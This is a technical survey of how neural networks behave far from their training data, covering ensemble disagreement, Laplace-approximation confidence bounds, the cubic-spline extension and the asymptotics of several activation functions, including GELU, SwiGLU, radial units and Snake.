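Disagreement among an ensemble's networks is a useful warning only if it is large where the predictions are wrong. Rocha and colleagues tested whether this holds in regression, where the spread of the networks' predictions measures uncertainty. They trained six networks on 1,200 values of sin(x² + y²) from a quarter ring between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, then tested the ensemble between 2.2 and 4 units from the origin.

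The target stays between −1 and 1, but the ensemble's error was above 4. The disagreement among its networks was less than a quarter of the error. On a second target, 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, the error at unfamiliar distances was 2.42, and the disagreement was only 9 percent of that.

Rocha and colleagues attribute this agreement to every ReLU member extrapolating affinely in the same direction, for the same representational reason. The ray lemma explains why each member extrapolates in a straight line, but not why the slopes are similar. The slopes probably agree because the members fit the same data and so continue the same trend from the edge of that data.

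On a target such as x², an ensemble's error grows with the square of the distance from the training data, while the spread between its members grows at most in proportion to that distance. The ratio of spread to error therefore tends to zero, however many members the ensemble has.

Another ensemble computed r exactly and had to learn only how the second target depends on r. Building in this part of the answer made its disagreement reliable at unfamiliar angles, where its error was 0.046 and its disagreement was 1.85 times as large. At unfamiliar distances, its disagreement was again unreliable, and its error was 4.88, about twice that of the ordinary ensemble.

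The ensemble's fault is that its disagreement was so small compared with its error. Rocha and colleagues make a further, less convincing criticism that both disagreement and distance from the data rank the distant queries in the wrong order. The sine target repeats whenever x² + y² increases by 2π, so anyone who knows this can work out the answers to 56.3 percent of these queries from the training data. The ensemble disagreed more on those queries than on the rest (0.78 against 0.57), and they were also farther from the data on average. But a model without this knowledge, which periodic activations can partly supply, should be uncertain about all the distant queries.

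### A Gaussian distribution over the weights

Training many networks takes a lot of computation. A Bayesian approximation can average over infinitely many sets of weights after training only one. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights, commonly a Gaussian with mean zero, and multiplies it by the probability that the network assigns to the training labels. Normalizing the product gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of weights is given the data. Ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, searches for the peak θ* of this distribution.

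The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior by a Gaussian centered on θ*. At the peak, the first derivatives of the log posterior are zero, so to second order

−log p(θ | data) ≈ constant + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. This is the negative log of a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance Σ = H⁻¹. Weights that the training data pin down get a small variance, and combinations of weights that the data do not constrain keep the variance of the prior.

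Turning this distribution into a confidence requires two more approximations. Kristiadi and colleagues first treat the output as linear in the weights near θ*:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ*) + d·(θ − θ*),

where d is the list of derivatives of the output at x. For a classifier with two classes and one logit, the logit at x is then Gaussian, with mean m = f(x; θ*) and variance v = dᵀΣd.

We now need the average of the sigmoid over this Gaussian, which has no closed form. The function Φ(λa) with λ = √(π/8) is close to the sigmoid of a and has the same slope at zero, and we can average it exactly. If Z is an independent standard Gaussian number, Φ(λa) is the probability that Z is at most λa. For random a, the difference Z − λ(a − m) is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 + λ²v, so the average is Φ(λm/√(1 + λ²v)). Replacing Φ by the sigmoid again gives a probability of sigmoid(z), with

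z = m / √(1 + (π/8)v).

The probit formula shrinks the logit but never changes its sign, so the averaged classifier predicts the same class as the original for every input and has the same accuracy.

### Why the limit is below 1

Past the last kink, m grows in proportion to the distance t, with some slope g. The derivatives in d also grow in proportion to t, because they are derivatives of an expression that is affine in t. The standard deviation √v therefore grows like st for some constant s. Both the numerator and the denominator of z are then proportional to t, and

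|z| → √(8/π)·|g|/s, or about 1.6·|g|/s.

If the standard deviation grows by 1 per unit of distance, the confidence tends to 0.83 for a slope of 1 and to 0.99 for a slope of 3.

Computing the average exactly gives a limit of Φ(|g|/s), the same as for an infinitely large ensemble. Every sampled logit eventually goes to plus or minus infinity, so the average depends only on how many go each way. The exact limits for the two slopes are 0.84 and 0.9987, so the probit formula understates the remaining overconfidence for steep slopes.

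Kristiadi and colleagues proved upper bounds on the limit for two classes. Their Theorem 2.3 covers a Gaussian distribution over all the weights of a network with at least as many parameters as inputs. Let u be the gradient of the trained network in the region where the ray ends, and let J contain the derivatives of u with respect to the parameters. Under the probit formula, the limiting confidence is at most

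sigmoid(‖u‖ / (s_min(J)·√((π/8)·λ_min(Σ)))),

where s_min is the smallest singular value and λ_min the smallest eigenvalue. Theorem 2.4 covers a cheaper version in which only the last layer's weights are random. If their mean is w* and their covariance is Σ, the limiting confidence is at most

sigmoid(‖w*‖ / √((π/8)·λ_min(Σ))).

Hence the paper's advice to be "just a bit" Bayesian: making one layer random is enough to rule out certainty.

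The last-layer bound follows from two inequalities. Let h be the vector of values in the last hidden layer. Then |m| = |w*·h| is at most ‖w*‖‖h‖, and v = hᵀΣh is at least λ_min(Σ)‖h‖². Substituting these into the probit formula cancels ‖h‖ and gives the bound. The proof does not use distance from the data, so the bound holds at every input, including the training examples. If the averaged classifier is 99 percent confident about even one training example, the bound is at least 0.99. The theorem therefore keeps confidence below a fixed value less than 1, but it cannot show that confidence is lower far from the data than near it.

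The second part of both theorems shows that, beyond some distance from the origin, the confidence of a network without biases is no higher than its limit. This is because gt/√(1 + (π/8)s²t²) increases with t for positive g, so moving outward along a ray from the origin never lowers the averaged classifier's confidence. Any fall in confidence along such a ray must therefore come from the biases.

The user can lower the limit by increasing the variance of the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence falls as this variance grows and approaches the single network's confidence as the variance shrinks to zero. A large variance also makes the classifier less confident on ordinary inputs, so they chose a compromise by rewarding good predictions on held-out images and uncertainty on images of uniform noise.

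### Results on scaled noise

To test the two-class case, Kristiadi and colleagues took the two most easily confused classes from each of four image collections. They applied the Laplace approximation to the last layer only and compared average confidence on test images and on noise images multiplied by 100.

| Training images | Test images: single network | Test images: averaged | Noise × 100: single network | Noise × 100: averaged |
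|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 50.6% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

Confidence on noise fell close to the ideal 50 percent in three of the four cases. Confidence on ordinary test images also fell, by 19 to 28 percentage points, while accuracy stayed the same. The averaged networks are therefore underconfident on those images, unless the original networks were overconfident by that much.

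The noise test is also easier than it looks. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance using uniform noise, then tested the result on scaled uniform noise. Noise images differ little in direction, so the test mostly measures confidence along the rays they had tuned the method for.

The two-class formula didn't apply when they used all 10 or 100 classes, so they averaged the predictions of sampled networks. They also tried two approximations that covered all layers. The diagonal one ignores correlations between weights, and the Kronecker-factored one keeps some of them. The average confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000 was as follows.

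| Training images | Single network | Last layer random | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 60.7% | 61.8% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 41.5% | 37.1% |

The last-layer method did best on three datasets and failed completely on MNIST, although Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods perform well in this test. According to the voting account, almost every sampled last layer probably favoured the same digit. The theorems do not cover this case because they apply only to problems with two classes.

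The good results are about as low as the sampling allows. The last-layer method averaged 100 sampled networks. If each network assigns all its probability to one class, and all ten classes are equally likely, the class with the most votes still gets about 15 percent of them by chance. With 100 classes, it gets about 4 percent. The results were close to these values, at 17.4 percent for CIFAR-10 and 5.9 percent for CIFAR-100.

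The last-layer method also takes little computation. Fitting it for CIFAR-10 took 23 seconds, and predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the single network. The all-layer methods took 100 and 151 seconds for the same predictions.

The gain was smaller nearer the data. Averaging lowered the MNIST classifier's average confidence on handwritten letters from 82.3 to 70.2 percent. But the chance that a digit received higher confidence than a letter rose only from 89.2 to 92.0 percent, so confidence did not separate letters from digits much better than before.

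### Letting the variance grow with the cube of distance

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU units. Each unit's output grows at most in proportion to distance, so the variance from a finite number of units with random weights grows at most with the square of distance. To fix this, they add infinitely many units, with kinks spread evenly from the origin to infinity.

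With one input variable, the added units are max(0, x − c), one for each kink position c > 0. Each has an independent Gaussian weight with mean zero. As the kinks get closer together and the variance of each weight shrinks to match, the variance of the sum at x tends to an integral over the units that are on:

τ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = τ²x³/3,

where τ² sets the overall scale. The variance grows with the cube of distance because moving outward keeps switching on new units. A mirror-image set, max(0, −x − c), covers negative x.

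This random sum is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. For 0 < x ≤ x′, this is the cubic spline kernel, τ²(x²x′/2 − x³/6). For inputs with n coordinates, Kristiadi and colleagues average the one-dimensional kernels over the coordinates.

Infinite width is not enough, because the kinks also have to continue at a constant density away from the origin. Under the standard Gaussian initialization, an infinitely wide ReLU network is also a Gaussian process, but most of its kinks lie near the origin, and its variance grows only with the square of distance.

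The method adds the random function to a trained network whose weights have a Gaussian distribution, using an independent copy for each class. Since the cubic spline kernel is almost zero near the origin, the added function hardly affects predictions on data that have been centered and scaled to lie there. The training data also provide almost no information about this function, so its posterior far from the data is approximately its prior. The user can therefore add it after training without fitting it to the data, and the mean logits stay the same.

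Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence then tends to exactly 1/K along every ray from the origin, for any number of classes K. They used the linear approximation in the weights and a multi-class version of the probit formula, which multiplies each mean logit by 1/√(1 + (π/8)v) before the softmax, where v is the logit's variance. At distance t along the ray, the mean grows like t and v like t³, so the scaled logits shrink to zero like 1/√t and the softmax becomes uniform.

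The result also holds without these approximations. The added noise in each logit has a standard deviation proportional to t^(3/2), while the trained logits grow only like t, so the noise eventually dominates. Each sampled classifier still tends to certainty, but about whichever class gets the largest noise. The noise has the same distribution for every class, so each class is chosen equally often and the exact average also tends to 1/K.

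Convergence to the limit is slow. The table shows a two-class example in which the logit's mean is t. The Gaussian weights contribute t² to its variance, and the added function contributes t³/3.

| Distance t | Single network | Gaussian weights | With the added function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 100 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.831 | 0.568 |
| 1,000 | 1 (to hundreds of digits) | 0.831 | 0.522 |

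If only one feature is extreme, convergence is even slower, because the kernel averages over all coordinates. For an image with 784 pixels, increasing a single pixel contributes t³/(3 × 784) instead of t³/3. This term exceeds t² only beyond a distance of 2,352, compared with 3 in the table. A larger τ² speeds up convergence but may add noise near the data.

The guarantee also applies where high confidence would be right. With the added function, the boiler alarm from the background section would still predict a fault at extreme temperatures, but its confidence would fall toward 50 percent as the temperature rose.

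### The added function near the data

The variance grows slowly near the origin, so the basic method has little effect on unfamiliar inputs close to the data. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also applied the kernel to the hidden layers' values, after centering and scaling them. An image can be close to the training images in pixel space but far from them in a hidden layer, which makes the added variance large. They tuned one scale τ² per layer for accurate probabilities on held-out images, with or without an extra term that rewards uncertainty on artificial noise images.

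In the first experiment, 1,000 test images from each of the four collections were multiplied by increasing factors. With the last-layer Laplace method, confidence levelled off above 1/K, the value for a uniform prediction over K classes, and the gap was largest on MNIST. The extended version reached 1/K at a modest factor and barely changed the confidence on the original images.

They then measured how well confidence separates ordinary test images from five other sets of images. The table shows the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95 percent, so lower is better.

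| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 28.2% | 38.9% | 17.8% | 72.2% |
| Ensemble | 23.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% | 74.7% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| Extended, tuned on held-out images | 3.9% | 29.6% | 13.8% | 65.8% |
| Extended, tuned with noise images too | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

The ensemble did better than a single network on MNIST and SVHN and worse on the other two datasets. The extension improved on last-layer Laplace on all four, by a wide margin on MNIST and by much less on the rest. The lowest error rate on CIFAR-100 was still 63 percent. The extension's gains come from the kernels in the hidden layers and their tuning, not from the theorem about infinite distance.

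Tuning with noise images made calibration on ordinary test images slightly worse. When Kristiadi and colleagues replaced the noise with small photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, detection of unfamiliar images improved but calibration got even worse. They attribute this conflict to having only one adjustable scale per layer. Unfamiliar images often lie close to the training images, and a single scale cannot make the variance large for one group and small for the other.

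## How other activation functions behave far away

Far from the training data, a network's behavior depends on how its activation function handles very large positive and negative inputs. Sigmoid and tanh level off, so the logits approach constants, although the resulting confidence can still be high. GELU and SiLU, which are smooth functions similar to ReLU, lead to the same linear growth and the same certainty as ReLU. Gated units can make the logits grow quadratically, Gaussian radial units bring confidence down to 1/K for K classes, and periodic units make the logits keep oscillating.

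### Sigmoid and tanh

Ziyin and colleagues proved that the output of a tanh network tends to a constant along any ray from the origin, and that this constant depends only on the ray's direction. On the ray tv, a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b outputs tanh(t w·v + b). As t grows, this tends to 1 if w·v is positive and to −1 if w·v is negative, and it stays at tanh(b) if w·v is zero. The output of the first hidden layer therefore tends to a fixed vector. The later layers are continuous functions of that output, so the network's output converges too. The same argument works for sigmoid units, whose limits are 1 and 0.

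Except in directions where some w·v is zero, the limit of a tanh network's output depends only on which first-layer units tend to 1 and which to −1, so there are only finitely many possible limits. With two inputs and n first-layer units, these directions form at most 2n sectors, and the output tends to a single constant within each sector.

Bounded logits keep confidence below 1, but it can still be very close to 1. Suppose the last hidden layer has 100 tanh units, and the weights from each unit to two logits differ by 0.1. The gap between the logits can then reach 10, which gives a two-class confidence of 0.99995. Cross-entropy training pushes the weights toward such gaps.

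The constant can also lie well outside the range of the training targets. Rocha and colleagues fitted a sigmoid network with 64 hidden units to x² between −3 and 3, where the target is at most 9. The network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and near 23 on the other. Units that are only partly on at the edge of the data switch fully on further out, and each then adds its full output weight to the plateau. The error grows without limit because the output stays bounded while x² keeps growing, although Rocha and colleagues conclude that the error stays bounded too.

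A constant is also a poor continuation of a wave. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a tanh network with five hidden layers of 256 units on sin(x) between −π and π. Between π and 3π, the network's mean absolute error was 155.9 percent of the target's mean absolute value, whereas predicting zero everywhere would have given an error of 100 percent.

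Tanh networks extrapolated well when Xu and colleagues trained them on sums of tanh functions, provided the training range was wide enough. The training inputs ranged from −100 to 100, and the test inputs from −200 to 200. But tanh(x) is within 0.001 of its limit once |x| exceeds 3.8, so the target was already nearly flat over about 96 percent of each input's training range, and the networks only had to extend those constant values.

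### GELU and SiLU

GELU is zΦ(z), where Φ is again the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. SiLU, also called Swish, is z times the sigmoid of z. Both approach z for large positive z and 0 for large negative z. GELU never differs from ReLU by more than 0.17, and SiLU never by more than 0.28.

If a GELU network and a ReLU network have the same weights and biases, their outputs differ by at most a fixed constant over the whole input space. The proof is the same layer-by-layer bound that compared a ReLU network with its bias-free version, except that each layer adds at most 0.17 instead of the size of its biases. Divided by the distance t, the constant tends to 0, so the GELU network's f(tv)/t tends to f₀(v), the output of the bias-free ReLU network with the same weights. If f₀(v) has a unique largest entry, confidence tends to 1 in direction v, as it does for ReLU. A ReLU network is exactly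 linear beyond its last kink, whereas a GELU network has no kinks and only approaches a straight line. Ziyin and colleagues remark that their proof for ReLU also carries over to Swish.

A single GELU unit grows on one side and fades to zero on the other, which might suggest that a GELU network with one input grows on one side only. Rocha and colleagues show why this is wrong. Two units with opposite input weights add up to

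GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x(Φ(x) − Φ(−x)),

which approaches |x| on both sides. They also fitted a GELU network with 64 hidden units to x² between −3 and 3. After training, 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The slope far to the right was +5.50 and the slope far to the left was −5.93, close to the target's slopes of 6 and −6 at the edges of the data. At x = 200 the network's output was about 1,100 and at x = −200 about 1,180, compared with a true value of 40,000.

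They repeated the fit with widths from 4 to 128 and three random initializations for each width. In 14 of the 15 networks, the output grew on both sides. In the other network, every input weight ended up positive, so the output on the left returned to the output bias.

### Gated units

A gated unit multiplies two linear functions of the input, usually after applying an activation to one of them. A SwiGLU unit without biases, for example, computes

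SiLU(w·x)·(u·x).

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) defines this unit and several related ones. SwiGLU has since become standard in large language models. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2.

On the ray tv, the factor u·x is t(u·v). If w·v is positive, the gate SiLU(w·x) also grows in proportion to t, so the product grows like t². If w·v is negative, the gate shrinks exponentially and the product goes to zero. The table gives the growth of each kind of unit, assuming u·v is not zero.

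| Unit | Gate | Growth if w·v > 0 | Growth if w·v < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLU | sigmoid(w·x) | Linear | Fades to zero |
| Bilinear | w·x | Quadratic | Quadratic |
| ReGLU | ReLU(w·x) | Quadratic | Zero |
| GEGLU | GELU(w·x) | Quadratic | Fades to zero |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(w·x) | Quadratic | Fades to zero |

Stacking layers multiplies the exponents, so L layers of units that grow quadratically can grow like t^(2^L). A classifier built this way becomes certain sooner than a ReLU classifier. At t = 5, the less likely of two classes has a probability of about 0.7 percent if the gap between their logits is t, and about 10⁻¹¹ if the gap is t².

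Faster growth also enlarges the set of functions that a network can continue correctly. Two SwiGLU units are enough to compute x² exactly for every x, because

SiLU(x)·x + SiLU(−x)·(−x) = x²(sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(−x)) = x².

Training may not find this solution. Xu and colleagues tested a simpler source of quadratic growth, the activation z², on quadratic targets. They trained on inputs between −1 and 1 and tested between −5 and 5. Two-layer networks extrapolated well, but four-layer networks did not, because squaring three times in a row produces polynomials of degree up to 8.

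In a transformer, a normalization step usually bounds the input to each gated layer, so quadratic growth in one layer doesn't make the whole model's output grow quadratically. The growing part of the gate still affects performance on ordinary text. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing the large positive gate values in trained SwiGLU language models made them worse at both sizes tested, 9 and 30 million parameters.

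The paper's alternative, MemGLU, replaces SiLU(g) with a constant times tanh(g)/cosh(g). The magnitude of this function rises to a peak and then decays exponentially as g moves away from zero in either direction. The decay outweighs the linear growth of the factor it multiplies, so the output of a feedforward network of MemGLU units without residual connections would approach the same constant as the input moves far away in almost any direction.

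### Gaussian radial units

A Gaussian radial unit responds to the distance between the input and a stored point, and its output fades to zero as that distance grows. Hein and colleagues analysed a classifier with one such unit for each of N training inputs xₗ and the logits

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²).

The parameter γ sets how quickly the units fade. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input, and let α be the largest value of Σₗ|αⱼₗ − αₖₗ| over all pairs of classes j and k. Their Theorem 3.2 states that if

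r² ≥ (1/γ)·log(α / log(1 + Kε)),

then the probability of every class is within ε of 1/K.

This holds because each exponential is at most exp(−γr²), so any two logits differ by at most α·exp(−γr²). By the condition, that difference is at most log(1 + Kε), so the ratio of any two class probabilities is at most 1 + Kε. Each probability is therefore at most (1 + Kε)/K = 1/K + ε and at least 1/(K(1 + Kε)) ≥ 1/K − ε.

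With γ = 1, α = 10, ten classes and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.2. Beyond it, every class has a probability between 9 and 11 percent. The size of the coefficients has little effect on this distance, since raising α from 10 to 10,000 increases it only to 3.4. The formula has no output biases, and adding them would make the probabilities tend to the softmax of the biases instead of 1/K.

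Unlike the confidence theorem for ReLU networks, this theorem gives an actual distance, but γ is hard to choose in practice. Two images with 784 pixels that differ by 0.1 in every pixel are 2.8 apart. With γ = 1, a test image that far from all the training images would get a confidence of at most 11 percent, even if it were an ordinary digit. Lowering γ to 0.01 raises the required distance to about 22, but no two images of this size are more than 28 apart, so the guarantee would cover few images, if any.

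In regression, the output of a network of radial units returns to zero far from the data, or to the output bias if there is one. This is no better than the plateau of a sigmoid network unless that value is a sensible default.

### Periodic units and Snake

None of the networks so far can continue a wave indefinitely. A sine unit, sin(w·x + b), can, because along a ray it keeps oscillating at a frequency of w·v. Ziyin and colleagues wanted this property in an activation that is easier to train than a sine. They proposed Snake,

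Snake(x) = x + sin²(ax)/a,

where a sets the frequency of the ripple. Its slope is 1 + sin(2ax), which is never negative, so Snake never decreases.

They proved that networks with one hidden layer of Snake units can approximate any piecewise smooth periodic function over the entire real line. The approximation improves as the width grows and is uniform if the function is continuous. The proof starts from the Fourier series, which writes a periodic function as a sum of sines and cosines, and then builds each cosine from two Snake units with opposite inputs. Their linear parts cancel:

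Snake(x) + Snake(−x) = 2sin²(ax)/a = (1 − cos(2ax))/a.

A sine is a shifted cosine, so 4m Snake units can represent the first m frequencies of a Fourier series exactly.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training has to make the linear parts cancel. Snake(z) differs from z by at most 1/a. By the same layer-by-layer induction as for GELU, a Snake network of any depth therefore stays within a fixed constant of the linear network that results from removing all its activations. Far away, its output is a single affine function of the input plus a bounded ripple, with slope

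Wₘ⋯W₂W₁v

in direction v. A leftover slope of 0.001 per unit shifts the predictions by 1 at a distance of 1,000, which is as much as the amplitude of sin(x).

This linear trend makes a classifier asymptotically overconfident again. If Wₘ⋯W₁v has a unique largest entry, confidence tends to 1 in direction v. In the opposite direction all the slopes change sign, so confidence tends to 1 for the class that had the smallest entry.

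Ziyin and colleagues tested Snake at much shorter distances. On sin(x), a Snake network learned the right frequency and continued the wave with a slightly wrong amplitude. On weekly temperatures from the island of Minamitorishima, it continued the yearly cycle, while ReLU and tanh networks did not even fit the training data. The researchers also trained networks on 25 readings of one person's body temperature over ten days, all between 35.5 and 37.5 °C. Twenty days after the last reading, the ReLU and tanh networks predicted more than 39 °C. The Snake network stayed in the normal range and put the daily minimum at about 4 a.m., although none of the readings came from between midnight and 8 a.m. The researchers had no test set for this task, so they compared the predictions with general knowledge about body temperature.

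Their financial example is less persuasive. They trained networks on a US stock index from 1995 to January 2020 and tested them on the next four months. Snake had the lowest mean squared error, 0.0089 compared with 0.0113 for ReLU. The Snake network also forecast a slump lasting until early 2022, but US share prices reached record highs in 2021.

*Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) used the same setup and got worse results. Training often increased the Snake networks' frequencies instead of finding the Fourier solution. When the frequency was trainable, the networks failed to learn even the Snake function itself.

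### Finding the frequency

Ziyin and colleagues attribute the difficulty of training sine units to the way the sine function repeatedly rises and falls. Shifting a unit's input by 2π leaves its output unchanged, which creates infinitely many local minima.

A single unit shows how narrow the path to the right solution can be. Suppose cos(ωx) has to fit the target cos(ω₀x) on data between −T and T. The mean squared error is approximately

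1 − sin(u)/u, with u = (ω − ω₀)T.

This error falls steadily toward the correct frequency only if |u| is below about 4.5. At larger |u| it oscillates around 1, and gradient descent stops in the nearest local minimum. A longer stretch of data determines the frequency more precisely but also makes it harder to find.

Xu and colleagues' cosine test had this problem. Their target was a sum of functions cos(2πx), with training inputs between −100 and 100. A single unit would have to start with a frequency within 0.045 of 6.28. A wide network starts with many different frequencies, so at least one is more likely to be close enough. Even so, Xu and colleagues used only one or two input dimensions because cosine networks were hard to train on more, and they reported only networks whose training error was below a threshold. These networks extrapolated cosines well up to ±200.

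A network given a slightly wrong frequency can fit the training data well and still extrapolate badly. Aguilar and colleagues supplied networks with sines and cosines of the inputs, which amounts to a periodic first layer with fixed frequencies. On their benchmark of periodic functions, the error outside the training range was 0.008 with the exact frequency, 0.258 with a frequency 10 percent too low, and 0.554 without periodic inputs. Within the training range, the wrong frequency gave a lower error than the exact one, 0.004 against 0.008. A wave whose frequency is off by 10 percent takes five cycles to fall half a cycle out of step, so the mistake shows only further from the training data.

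Learning the frequencies did not reliably solve this. In another of their tasks, the label depended only on a position in a repeating sequence. Networks given the exact period had errors of about 0.2 percent or less on later positions. All the alternatives, including encodings with trainable frequencies, had errors between about 5.5 and 99 percent. Guessing gives an error of 99.6 percent.

### Periodic inputs and layers

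If a network's only inputs are sines and cosines with a common period, its output repeats with that period, whatever activation functions it uses. A ReLU network with the inputs sin(x) and cos(x) therefore has logits that stay bounded however far x is from the training data. In Aguilar and colleagues' sine experiment, these inputs reduced the error between π and 3π from 155.9 to 0.3 percent, because each point there had the same sine and cosine as some training point.

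The repetition has to match the target. In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) scaled the input to between 0 and 1 and encoded it with sines and cosines of frequency 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. They trained networks on inputs below 0.7 and tested them on the rest. The networks continued waves with 24 cycles over the full range but failed on waves with 22.63 cycles.

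A likely reason is that a wave with an even number of cycles repeats after half the range, and so do all the encoded frequencies except the lowest. Inputs from 0.7 to 1 therefore have almost the same encoding as those from 0.2 to 0.5, which were in the training data. A wave with 22.63 cycles does not repeat after half the range or the whole range. The encoding repeats beyond 1, so the prediction at 1.3 must equal the one at 0.3.

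Powell and colleagues' own method encodes the input by its binary digits. It continued all four waveforms they tried at 22.63 cycles, but both it and the sines and cosines did poorly at 17 cycles. The method covers only numbers from 0 to 1, so it cannot extrapolate without limit. The training data must also extend past 0.5 for the first digit to take both values.

*Fourier Residual Networks Achieve Spectral Accuracy for Discontinuous Functions* (2026) contains another example of unwanted repetition. It constructs a deep periodic network that approximates a single step between −1 and 1 very accurately. The network has period 4, so its output at x = 3 equals its output at x = −1, on the other side of the step.

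Fourier analysis networks combine periodic and ordinary units. *FAN* (2024) reports that they modelled periodic functions far better than standard networks and transformers, both inside and outside the training range. According to the formula in *SEMamba++* (2026), a paper on restoring speech recordings, each layer outputs

cos(xWₚ), sin(xWₚ) and σ(xW + b)

side by side, where σ is typically GELU. The sines and cosines stay between −1 and 1, but the GELU part grows linearly. Replacing all the periodic units by zero changes the output by at most a constant, so these networks have the far-field slopes of the remaining GELU network. A classifier of this kind still becomes certain along almost every ray where those slopes differ.

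Fourier analysis networks have also slightly improved language modelling and image recognition, but probably not because of periodicity. *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) points out that the patterns in such data repeat over time or space, while a sine unit's output repeats as its input value increases. These are the same only when time or position is itself a numerical input. In the paper's experiments, sine units helped, cosine units tended to hurt, and other activations with a similar shape near zero gave similar gains.

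### Why periodic units give stationary priors

Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021) showed in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* that periodic units make a Bayesian neural network's prior uncertainty the same everywhere.

Take a very wide network with one hidden layer of units √2·sin(wx + b) and independent random output weights with mean zero. Let w come from a symmetric distribution and b from a uniform distribution over a full cycle. With suitable scaling, the network's random function is a Gaussian process, and the covariance between its values at x and x′ is

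κ(x, x′) = E[2 sin(wx + b) sin(wx′ + b)].

Since 2 sin A sin B = cos(A − B) − cos(A + B), this equals

E[cos(w(x − x′))] − E[cos(w(x + x′) + 2b)].

The second average is zero because b is spread evenly over a full cycle, so the covariance depends only on x − x′. A prior with this property is called stationary. Its variance κ(x, x) is 1 at every input, whereas the prior variance of a ReLU network grows with the square of distance.

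The distribution of w determines how quickly the covariance falls. Standard Gaussian weights give exp(−(x − x′)²/2). Weights from a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails, give the Matérn kernels, a widely used family whose random functions can be rougher. Meronen and colleagues obtained similar but approximate results for a triangle wave and a periodic version of ReLU.

Far from the data, the covariance with every training input tends to zero, so the data no longer affect the prediction. The table shows this for the Gaussian case after one noise-free observation of the value 1 at x = 0.

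| Distance from the observation | Mean prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.9999 |

If a classifier uses an independent function of this kind for each of its K logits, the classes become interchangeable far from the data, and the averaged probabilities tend to 1/K. The cubic spline construction needs a variance that grows with distance to achieve this, but this classifier does not, because its mean logits return to zero.

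Meronen and colleagues distinguish these priors from locally stationary ones, such as those of random radial units. Under locally stationary priors, the prior variance also fades to zero far away, so a regression model's predictions return to zero with almost no uncertainty.

The image experiments changed only the activation and the weight prior of the last hidden layer, so stationarity applies to the values entering that layer rather than to the pixels. On rotated handwritten digits, all models had similar accuracy, but the ReLU model was overconfident and the stationary models were less so. The locally stationary model was also less overconfident than the ReLU model, so the test does not show a particular advantage of periodic units.

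### Near-repetition far away

The return to prior uncertainty relies on infinitely many frequencies, but an actual network has finitely many. With one hidden layer of N sine units, its output along a ray is

f(t) = Σᵢ aᵢ sin(ωᵢt + bᵢ),

plus a constant if there is an output bias. Now look for a shift S for which every product ωᵢS is close to a multiple of 2π. Moving from t to t + S then leaves every unit almost unchanged, and therefore the output too. Dirichlet's theorem on simultaneous approximation guarantees such shifts for any finite set of frequencies, any tolerance and arbitrarily large distances. If the classifier is 99 percent confident about a training example, it will be almost exactly that confident again at infinitely many points along every ray from that example.

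For instance, a two-class classifier with the logit 3cos(x) + 3cos(√2·x) has 99.75 percent confidence at x = 0. Its confidence is 99.67 percent at x = 31.4, after five cycles of the first cosine and slightly more than seven of the second. At x = 75.4, after 12 cycles of the first, it is 99.74 percent.

Close repetitions become extremely rare as the number of units grows. If no whole-number relation links the frequencies, the share of shifts that bring all N units to within a tenth of a cycle of their starting points is 0.2^N, or one in 25 for two units and about 10⁻²¹ for 30.

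However, a single trained network can be overconfident far from the data even if its output never repeats. Suppose many sine units contribute similar amounts to a two-class logit, and the logit's root-mean-square value along the ray is 3. The logit's values then follow a roughly Gaussian distribution, and about a third of distant points get a confidence above 95 percent. Low confidence far from the data has to come from averaging over networks.

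How well averaging works depends on which weights are random. Suppose each frequency has both a sine and a cosine unit, and only the output weights are random. The prior covariance at distance r is then

(1/N)·Σᵢ cos(ωᵢr),

where N is now the number of frequencies. This sum does not tend to zero as r grows. Its typical size is 1/√(2N), or about 0.13 for 30 frequencies and 0.02 for 1,000, and it occasionally comes back close to 1. When it does, the model's uncertainty falls almost to its level at the training data. A method that makes only the last layer Bayesian has this weakness.

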